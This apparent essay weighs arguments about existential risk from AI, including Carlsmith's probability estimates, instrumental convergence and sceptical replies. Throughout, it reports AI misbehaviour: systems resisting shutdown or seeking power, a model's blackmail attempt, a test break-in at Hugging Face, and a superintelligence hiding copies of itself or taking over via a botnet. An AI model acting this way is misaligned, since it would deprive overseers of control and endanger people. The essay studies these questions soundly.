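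Mathematicians and computer scientists have tried to prove that most possible goals favour seeking power. The most influential theorems come from a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which treats power as the ability to reach valuable future states. In a simplified case, an agent can either let someone switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose later among three others. If we assign values to the four outcomes at random, there is a 75 per cent chance that the best one requires staying on, so most possible goals favour staying on. If staying on offers 99 outcomes instead of three, the share of goals that favour it rises to 99 per cent.

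Thorstad argues that neither these theorems nor the informal arguments establish the catastrophic claim. In the simplified case, an agent can stay on without harming anyone or giving anything up, whereas taking power from humanity would involve both. The calculation also counts possible goals, which doesn't show how likely a trained system is to have any of them, because training does not pick goals at random.

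Grace argues that trying to take over the universe can be a poor way to get what one wants. Control of the universe might help her find a partner, for example, but trying to seize it would be a ridiculous way to find one. Suppose an AI system expects to achieve a share *s* of what it wants by ordinary means. If it attempts a takeover, it gets everything with probability *p*, and otherwise people shut it down and it gets nothing. The attempt is worthwhile only if *p* is greater than *s*. A system that expects to get 90 per cent of what it wants by cooperating should try only if its chance of success is above 90 per cent, but one that expects to get 10 per cent needs only a chance above 10 per cent. Grace also notes that a system that cares only about the near future, such as the timed chess game it is playing, has little use for a long campaign to gain power.

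*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) uses decision theory to analyse the instrumental convergence thesis. Tarsney finds "an element of truth" in the thesis but thinks it may have little predictive value, because we often cannot say which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing what it wants. The thesis is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. It may therefore be of little use for predicting how today's systems will behave, but more useful for the systems that people fear.

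Each kind of instrumental goal also needs its own argument. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) concludes that the argument that AI systems would resist shutdown needs substantial extra assumptions, and that the experimental evidence is not yet strong enough to replace them. The legal scholar Peter Salib doubts that AI systems would want to improve themselves, because they might be unable to control the goals of their improved successors. If he is right, one supposed source of danger would also be an obstacle to an intelligence explosion. Chalmers calls this kind of obstacle a motivational defeater.

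Researchers have begun to look for such tendencies in real models. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tests versions of the language model OLMo-3 saved during training, using questions in six categories based on the classic instrumental goals. Another model scores each answer from 0 to 1, and answers above 0.5 count as instrumental. Such tests can show whether a particular kind of training makes these answers more common. However, they measure only what a model writes, and a model might write about avoiding shutdown without trying to avoid it, or intend to avoid it without writing about it.

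### Goals that go wrong in training

The premise about unsafe goals has the most direct evidence. Developers reward a system for something they can measure, and it may learn to achieve that without doing what they wanted. OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The boat went round in circles because this earned more points than finishing the race. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, calls the evidence for such "specification gaming" strong and also describes a healthcare system trained to predict costs. It rated Black patients as less sick than equally sick white patients because hospitals had spent less on them.

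A system can also learn the wrong goal from correct rewards, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In one experiment, a program that had learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Hadshar found few examples of this and none that was harmful in itself. In 2023 there was also no public example of a misaligned AI system seeking power. A model's attempt at blackmail and the break-in at Hugging Face now qualify this finding, although both happened during tests and neither came close to an attempt to disempower humanity.

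The disagreement is mostly about the degree of misalignment. Thorstad says that a system which valued green tea slightly too much would already be misaligned. A catastrophe requires one that cares far too little about human disempowerment, or cares so much about something else that it would accept disempowerment to get it. He doubts that language models will be that misaligned, because they understand moral considerations well. Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that induces tumours in every living person to find a cure for cancer as fast as possible. When Thorstad gave GPT-4o this goal and suggested that method, it refused and explained why the method was wrong.

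This is good evidence that, contrary to the assumption in the tumour story, developers no longer have to write down human values in a formula. It is weaker evidence about what a system would do with real power, because a system that did not care about morality could give the same answer without hindering its own goals, as with the friendly chatbot.

Grace makes a similar argument about small errors in a system's values. People's values already differ, so a system whose values fall within the human range may be no worse a ruler than a stranger. Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile, because a future that lacked only one of them, such as our dislike of boredom, could be worthless. Grace compares this with leaving the nose off a drawing of a face, as a child drawing from memory might. Programs that learn from photographs produce faces with noses, and a program that learned values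 from examples might be equally accurate. A commenter on her essay replied that anyone can check a picture of a face, whereas people can't see values directly, and behaviour often doesn't reflect them. Grace makes an exception for a system that only pretends to have the values its developers want, since its real values could be anything.

### Losing control

Even a system with bad goals is harmless if people can contain it. Bales and colleagues describe three ways AI systems could still gain enough power to be dangerous. They might be much more capable than any human, there might be very many copies of them, or people might give them power because the systems are useful, as when an army lets AI control its drones. Competition between companies and governments could lead them to deploy systems they do not fully trust.

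Grace doubts that intelligence brings as much power as this argument assumes. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the ocean. The difference comes from knowledge and cooperation accumulated over many generations. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with a genius like John von Neumann among them. Intelligence also seems to bring only moderate advantages among people. Grace cites estimates that someone with an IQ of 130 earns roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than an average person.

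These are good reasons not to expect one slightly superhuman system to overpower the world. They apply less well to large numbers of systems, which could read most of what people have written and, as Grace accepts, would probably coordinate better than people do. GovAI estimates that OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of 20 million expert researchers. If that is roughly right, AI systems would be on the scale of a society. How much power they gained would depend partly on whether people let them own property, sign contracts and run machinery.

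Grace's most general objection is that the same argument seems to prove that corporations will destroy us. Corporations pursue goals that differ from humanity's, and they can do things that no individual can. They cause serious problems, but most people do not expect them to end human civilisation. One answer is that corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders or talk to the press. Grace replies that the argument about AI must then include this difference. Its defenders can add the premise that AI systems will be able to act without human cooperation. This seems plausible for work done in software, but much less so at present for running power stations and chip factories, so the comparison with corporations keeps some force until machines can run those too.

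People may also learn from early failures. Carlsmith expects that AI systems would steal money or manipulate people on a large scale before any of them could disempower humanity, and that such incidents could lead to recalls, new laws or international agreements. Nuclear accidents, for example, helped reduce the use of nuclear power. He warns that learning from failures might not be enough if capabilities rise too quickly, if cautious developers cannot compete with reckless ones, or if misaligned systems behave well until it is too late to stop them.

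Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but cannot see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely. Bales and colleagues consider it unsettled whether advanced AI systems will seek power and whether an intelligence explosion will occur. They recommend that both sides pay more attention to the particular goals AI systems are likely to have, and they advise readers to treat the arguments as attempts to show that their conclusions are plausible, not proven or very probable. That advice seems right, because support for the premises is uneven. Specification gaming is well documented, but nobody has observed how a system would behave if it could take over.

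### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith assigned probabilities to the premises of such an argument. He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, and that make plans with a good understanding of how power works. They do not have to be superintelligent in Bostrom's sense. The table gives his probability for each premise, assuming all the previous ones are true. The last column gives the probability that that premise and all the previous ones are true. The short names for the premises are Thorstad's.

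| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility: people can build such systems at an acceptable cost | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
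| Power-seeking: some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: the loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5 per cent. In May 2022, a year after he published the report, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent, without giving new figures for the separate premises.

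Faster progress in AI would not have been enough on its own to bring Carlsmith's original result above 10 per cent. Even certainty that the systems would be possible by 2070 would have raised it only to 7.9 per cent. Doubling the figure for either alignment difficulty, from 40 to 80 per cent, or disempowerment would have been enough. Several smaller changes together can have the same effect. With 80 per cent for possibility, 50 for alignment difficulty, 70 for power-seeking and 50 for disempowerment, the result is 10.6 per cent.

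Carlsmith's total is easier to lower than to raise, because it is the product of six probabilities. One low probability is enough to make it low, so someone who expects catastrophe by this route needs all six to be high. Thorstad's criticism of instrumental convergence, for example, bears on the premises about alignment difficulty and power-seeking. Someone who accepted it and gave those premises 10 and 20 per cent, but kept Carlsmith's other figures, would get a total of 0.4 per cent.

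Carlsmith calls his numbers subjective and unstable. When he put in low and high values that he found defensible, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent, and his own central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. He adds that most people he discusses the subject with are worried about it, which may have influenced him in ways he cannot correct. The calculation lets a critic dispute a particular judgement and work out how much changing it would alter the result.

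### Whether many steps make the result too low

Yudkowsky has criticised estimates of this kind as examples of a "multiple stage fallacy". Anyone can make a claim look improbable by dividing it into many steps and giving each a moderate probability. If a cautious person never puts any step above 90 per cent, the combined probability cannot exceed about 53 per cent for six steps or 12 per cent for twenty, whatever the evidence.

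People may also fail to adjust their estimates for later steps enough when they assume that the earlier steps are true. Suppose there is an even chance that AI is hard to control, and that each of three safeguards has a 90 per cent chance of failing if it is hard and a 10 per cent chance if it is easy. The chance that all three fail is 36.5 per cent. Each safeguard has a 50 per cent chance of failing overall, but multiplying those three chances gives only 12.5 per cent, because it ignores what each failure implies about the others. Once one safeguard has failed, AI is probably hard to control, so the chance that the second fails rises to 82 per cent. If the second fails too, the chance for the third is 89 per cent. Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional on the earlier steps, as they should be, but he admits that he may not have adjusted them enough.

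The product can also be too low because the conclusion may be true even if a premise is false. For example, a laboratory might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore treats his result as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking that does not fit his six steps.

He answers the general objection by saying that a short argument depends on the same conditions but leaves them unstated. Some events do require many things to happen, he argues, and someone who guesses the final probability directly may overlook several of them. As a check, he restated the argument with only three premises: that the systems are possible (65 per cent), that safe ones are much harder to build (35 per cent), and that unsafe ones cause an existential catastrophe (20 per cent). These multiply to 4.6 per cent, close to the original result.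 He also estimated the probabilities that things would go well, and got about 95 per cent.

Carlsmith concedes that the check is weak, because he already knew the answer from the longer version and was used to thinking in its terms. A better check would randomly assign people to the three-premise or six-premise version and compare their estimates. If the six-premise group gave much lower estimates, the number of steps would be distorting the results, though it would remain unclear which group was closer to the truth.

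## Whether arguments about AI risk should state their assumptions

Carlsmith wrote his argument as six premises so that a critic could dispute one of them without rejecting the rest. Few people who write about AI risk do this. *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger*, a short essay, says that arguments about extinction often assume far too much without stating their assumptions. Whether writers ought to state their assumptions depends on what readers gain from it and how much readers can reasonably ask for.

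### What readers gain

Errors of reasoning are easier to see when an argument's premises are listed. Müller and Cannon, for example, wrote out two premises about superintelligence before objecting that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. Listing premises also helps in assessing sceptical arguments. An essay in the magazine Persuasion argues that self-improvement cannot run away because virtually all real processes reach a steady state. This shows at most that improvement will stop at some point. To reassure people who fear superintelligence, the essay also needs the premise that improvement will stop before machines become dangerous, which the remark about steady states does not support.

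Listing assumptions also helps opponents find the crux of their disagreement. When Scott Alexander replied to Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay on AI as a normal technology, he treated recursive self-improvement as the crux and was surprised that they hardly mentioned it. In a later guide on their blog, AI as Normal Technology, they explain that it is not a crux for them. They think the main limits on powerful AI lie outside the AI system, so better technical design cannot remove them. They admit that they could have said this much more explicitly.

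Readers who know an argument's premises can also tell which news should change their minds about it. Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that interest in their essay surged after OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many users, because they had predicted that AI would affect society slowly even if its capabilities kept improving fast. Neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough the next day should therefore have changed anyone's confidence in their view.

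Stating assumptions also lets the public see which parts of an argument come from science. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control as a risk that must be assessed. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined what experiments show about this risk. They chose eight properties that could help an AI system escape control, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy itself. They rated 19 studies by whether the tests measure the property, cover its full range and predict behaviour in real use. They found six of the eight properties "weakly plausible" on this evidence, and no study did well on predicting behaviour in real use. "Weakly plausible" describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not a probability. Experiments therefore lend some support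 to the fear of deceptive AI, but anyone who gives a percentage for loss of control is adding their own judgement.

### How much readers can ask for

It is reasonable to ask writers on AI risk to state the premises that their conclusions depend on and that informed people dispute. They cannot state every premise. Someone who argues for a speed limit outside a school assumes that most drivers will obey it, that children will go on walking to school, and that a child's life matters more than a minute of a driver's time. Nobody disputes these premises, so we do not ask for them to be stated. It would be unfair to hold an argument about AI to a stricter standard just because we dislike its conclusion.

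Long lists can also look more precise than they are. Carlsmith's product of six probabilities is one example, but lists without numbers can have the same problem. Uuk and colleagues rate situational awareness, roughly a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, as "weakly implausible". Stricter scoring would change the verdict to "highly implausible", and more generous scoring could change it to "weakly plausible". Uuk and colleagues report this, but someone who reads only the verdicts would not know how much they depend on the scoring. The paper also assesses each property separately and does not model how the properties would combine in one system.

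Some arguments need few premises. *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* has two. The first is that AI will probably change life on Earth more in a short time than anything since our species began. The second is that such rapid change is hard to steer, especially when the technology is new and powerful groups want different things. It concludes that the change might turn out to be very bad for people. The argument does not require superintelligence or an intelligence explosion, but its conclusion is correspondingly weak, since a government could not use it to decide how much to spend on prevention. Its first premise is also a strong claim. Narayanan and Kapoor, for instance, expect a smaller change, on the scale of electricity or the internet.

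Other arguments support their conclusion in several ways. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) describes two ways AI might cause human extinction. People might misuse it to create something like a biological weapon, or an AI system might pursue goals that conflict with human survival. Only the second typically assumes AI of at least human ability, so a critic who refutes that assumption has not answered the argument about misuse.

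Listing the premises of one route can therefore make the total risk look too low. But the routes may share premises. Suppose there are three routes, each with a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. If they are independent, the chance that at least one does is 27 per cent. Now suppose that all three require governments to react too late, which has a 20 per cent chance, and that if this happens, each route has an independent 50 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. Each route still has a 10 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one ends in catastrophe is only 17.5 per cent. A critic who showed that governments would react in time would answer all three arguments. Someone who appeals to several routes should therefore say which premises the routes share.

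### Whether a small probability is enough for precaution

Some people hope to avoid these disputes by appealing to precaution. They argue that a catastrophe would be so terrible that we should act if its probability is small but not negligible. This argument also has premises, which a metaphor by the mathematician Olle Häggström helps to identify.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, proposed that AI companies slow down so that safety work can keep up. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says the driver must stop. The metaphor assumes that a precipice is nearby, that the driver can stop, and that standing still is safe and does little harm. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) disputes the last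 two assumptions, calling a halt infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. Amodei has a personal reason to consider delay harmful, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Precaution supports a policy only if the policy creates less danger than it removes. Let *p* be the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, *e* the fraction of this risk that the policy removes, and *q* the probability that the policy causes an equally bad catastrophe of another kind. The policy lowers the total risk only if *pe* is greater than *q*. If *p* is 5 per cent and the policy removes a fifth of it, *q* must be below 1 per cent. Knowing that *p* is not negligible therefore doesn't justify the policy without estimates of *e* and *q*.

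The sceptic in Persuasion makes a related point by replacing "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" in the argument for banning superintelligence. AI might help people develop vaccines, deflect asteroids or prevent famines, so precaution could equally be a reason to build it. This argument works against anyone who thinks the mere possibility of catastrophe settles the matter. But the sceptic also calls rescue much more plausible than destruction, without estimating the probability of either. Slowing down would also only delay such protection. If the chance of a devastating asteroid strike were one in a million per year, a ten-year delay would add a risk of only about one in 100,000.

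Uuk and colleagues draw a more modest conclusion from precaution, recommending that governments respond to weak evidence of a catastrophic risk by investing in better evidence, without dismissing the risk or raising an alarm. This recommendation needs fewer assumptions because tests are cheap and seldom dangerous, but it does assume that better evidence will arrive in time. They also warn that researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties realistically, because doing so would be irresponsible.

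Governments can also look for policies that work whichever premises are true. CFG's *AI Preparedness*, a report on European policy, identifies twenty policies that do well in all five of its scenarios for the future of AI. This approach avoids choosing between the scenarios, but it assumes that the future will resemble at least one of them.

### Three sceptical arguments written out

Swoboda and colleagues noticed that critics of the focus on extinction mostly argue in opinion pieces and interviews, and seldom in academic papers, so they rewrote three popular sceptical arguments as numbered premises. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause in AI development. Readers therefore have some reason to check whether the reconstructions are fair.

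The "distraction argument" is that talk of extinction diverts attention from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. In the reconstruction by Swoboda and his co-authors, the first premise is that such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies focus the public on future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second premise is that these effects distract from present harm. They find little evidence that talk of extinction causes the effects. They think ChatGPT explains the investment better, and they note that executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries. On legislation, California's governor signed laws against deepfakes but vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks. A few examples from 2023 and 2024 cannot show that nobody was distracted, and Swoboda's group allows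 that there may be some trade-offs. Whatever the evidence shows, the argument's conclusion is about how people spend their attention, so it could be true even if AI were certain to kill everyone.

The "argument from human frailty" starts from the premise that AI endangers humanity only in combination with human failings, such as recklessness or malice. We have reason to reduce these failings anyway, so there is supposedly little need to spend much on studying takeovers by superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues reply that several researchers might make discoveries that are harmless separately but dangerous together. If this does not count as a human failing, the premise may be false. If it does, almost every technological disaster is due to human failings, and the premise is not specific to AI. They add that we may need to study takeovers to find out which failings matter most.

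The third argument is that people will have several checkpoints for stopping a dangerous superintelligence. They can refuse to build it, keep it away from weapons, avoid automating the whole economy, or switch it off. In the reconstruction, the conclusion is that people can prevent a catastrophe. Many people who fear AI agree, which is why they call for restrictions. A sceptic who concludes that a catastrophe is unlikely must also assume that people will use these checkpoints. Swoboda's group doubts this, because dangerous abilities may be hard to recognise and companies are competing. No leading laboratory joined the pause proposed in 2023. Anthropic has since promised to wait before using a new frontier model for research on improving AI, but Häggström points out that the wait is only 14 days.

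The reply to the later checkpoints also has an unstated premise. Swoboda and his colleagues argue that a superintelligence could hack into weapons systems, hide copies of itself and obtain resources without human help, because by definition it greatly exceeds human cognitive performance. This assumes that greater cognitive performance would be enough to overcome people who control the power stations and chip factories, which does not follow from the definition. Grace's example of the Stone Age genius casts doubt on this assumption.

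### Opposed worldviews and shared predictions

Narayanan and Kapoor present their position as a worldview, meaning a set of assumptions, vocabulary, interpretations of evidence, methods and predictions that reinforce one another. Its central claim is that AI helps or harms people when they use it, not when a laboratory develops it, and that its use spreads slowly because people have to build products, learn new skills and change organisations and laws. American air traffic control, for example, still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century. They conclude that society has many opportunities to influence the effects of AI, even if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

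The guide to AI as Normal Technology calls its main claim very weak and says many readers find it almost tautological. But it also mentions, in a parenthesis, the basic premise that superintelligence is "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined". That is a strong claim, which Chalmers, Bostrom and many others reject. It deserves more prominence, because a reader can agree that organisations adopt technology slowly without agreeing that superintelligence is impossible.

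They also warn that people who mix their worldview with that of *AI 2027* may end up with an inconsistent position. Yet they say that their arguments about the economy and about safety hardly overlap, and that readers can consistently accept one set without the other. This is a good reason to assess the premises separately. Someone may agree that businesses adopt AI slowly but doubt the claim that it doesn't seem particularly hard to control AI without aligning it. The break-in at Hugging Face is evidence about control, but it has little bearing on how quickly businesses adopt AI.

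In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with three of the people behind *AI 2027*. *Common Ground* lists eleven points of agreement, two of which concern "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can do, at least as well as the best people but faster and more cheaply. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until such systems exist. They also agree that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, it will not be a normal technology. They can agree on this second point while disputing whether strong AGI will come so soon, because the conditional does not assert that it will.

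Both sides also predicted that AI systems would soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks, but might still be unable to book a flight reliably in 2029. They expected AI to be at least as important as the internet. They also thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* side agreed only barely, with median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. The statement grew out of a workshop in July 2025, where participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. This agreement makes the dispute harder to settle, because a shared prediction that comes true favours neither side.

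Some of the shared predictions soon looked outdated. A year later, the *AI 2027* group expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The statement also predicted that AI systems would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That looks doubtful, since AI produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in 2026.

The policies they agreed on depend less on dates. According to Kapoor and colleagues, companies and governments should not let current AI systems control critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres. Independent auditors should examine the most advanced models, the law should protect whistleblowers better, and governments need enough expertise to follow the industry. Both sides also consider a secret intelligence explosion dangerous, although only *AI 2027* predicts that self-improvement will cause an explosion. They disagree about how to restrain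 very capable systems. *AI 2027* predicts that every other method of control will fail unless developers solve alignment, while Narayanan and Kapoor rely more on the other methods.

### How recent documents handle their assumptions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) distinguishes risks with robust evidence, such as harm from AI-generated media, from risks of future systems, for which the evidence comes from models, laboratory studies and theory. It also describes four OECD scenarios for 2030 and states what would lead to each. For example, progress might stall if larger training runs bring diminishing returns or investment drops sharply, and it might accelerate if researchers make major breakthroughs and AI contributes increasingly to its own development. Readers can track these conditions from year to year. But the report describes all four scenarios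 as plausible without giving their probabilities, and it recommends no policies, so governments have to add their own premises before they can use it to make a decision.

Amodei recommends a policy and gives two reasons for it. The first is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI helps to build AI. METR's measurements support faster progress, but economists dispute how much of it AI caused. The second is the incident at Hugging Face. He fears that in six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He calls this a worry, so readers can see that it is a judgement. It also depends on the premise that new systems will become much more capable without becoming much better aligned. In his second essay, Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that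 nobody can build AI safely. Readers can therefore see which premise matters to him, but outsiders cannot observe what a company believes.

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states its main condition. The conclusion applies if someone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, so it does not depend on a predicted date or an intelligence explosion. It does depend on the premise about alien preferences that Barnett and colleagues attack, and on the premise that nobody can correct or contain the superintelligence. Because the book concludes that everyone will die, not just that everyone might, it needs much stronger support for these premises than Amodei needs to argue for a slowdown.

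People may also disagree about whether a claim is an assumption. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei objected that arguments for disaster contain a hidden assumption that AI systems will be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". A commenter on the LessWrong post *On the Adolescence of Technology* replied that this is a carefully argued conclusion. Both could be right, because the conclusion of one argument is often a premise of the next. Writers who use the claim as a premise can avoid the charge of hiding it by citing the argument for it.

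A short statement can leave out its reasons. *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (Görgen, 2026) describes "We Must Act Now", a four-sentence statement from July 2026 signed by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates. Their signatures are evidence that many experts want action, but the signatories may have different or even incompatible reasons for wanting it.

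### One claim rewritten

The claim "AI that improves itself will soon escape our control" contains several predictions. Organisations that discuss the danger usually express it more cautiously. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, fully autonomous self-improvement has not happened yet and is not inevitable. GovAI writes that people may have little or no oversight of automated AI research, which would raise the risk of irreversibly losing control.

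Even "loss of control" needs a definition. Uuk and colleagues define it as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour, and the break-in at Hugging Face may already meet this definition. It does not meet the stricter definition used by Bengio and colleagues, which requires systems to operate outside anyone's control with no clear way of regaining it. The table uses the stricter definition.

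| Premise | Kind | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| "Improves itself" means designing and developing successors without human help, "escape our control" means that nobody has a clear way to regain control, and "soon" means by the end of 2030 | Definition | No observation, though other definitions would produce a different claim |
| AI systems already do a substantial and growing share of AI research | Measurement | Independent audits that contradict the companies' figures |
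| They will be able to do all of it well before the end of 2030 | Judgement | A share that stops growing because AI systems still fail at research that needs judgement |
| Progress will then accelerate sharply | Model result | Good estimates of *r* well below 1, or a severe shortage of chips for experiments |
| A highly intelligent system can have goals that are bad for people | Philosophical thesis | A convincing argument that intelligence guarantees good goals |
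| Some self-improving systems will have such goals and act on them | Judgement | Realistic tests in which systems stop deceiving people as they become more capable |
| People will not correct this in time | Judgement | Safety research that speeds up as much as other AI research, or enforced limits on the pace |
| The systems will be able to defeat later attempts to stop them | Judgement | Evidence that they cannot keep running without their developers' computers or human labour |

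The conclusion depends on the definitions and the four judgements. The measurement is evidence for the forecast of full automation. The model result only makes it less likely that people will correct mistakes in time, so an *r* below 1 would weaken the argument without refuting it. The philosophical thesis follows from the judgement that some systems will have bad goals, since whatever happens is possible. Someone who gives each of the four judgements an 80 per cent chance, assuming the previous ones are true, should give all four together a 41 per cent chance, and so should say only that self-improving AI may escape our control.

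Experiments on deception give weak support to the judgement about bad goals. Noahpinion's *Should We Pace AI Self-Improvement?* reports a result that counts against the judgement that people will be too slow to correct problems. On an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models achieved a 97 per cent improvement, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. One project is limited evidence, but if the result holds for other problems, automation could speed up safety research too.

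Someone who denies the conclusion needs only one of the four judgements to be false, but should say which one. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly deny that AI systems could overcome the limits that people and institutions place on them. The sceptic in Persuasion denies that AI systems will spontaneously develop goals of their own. Suppose an AI system pursued a goal nobody had given it, but its developers could easily switch it off. This would be evidence against the sceptic's position, but hardly any evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's.
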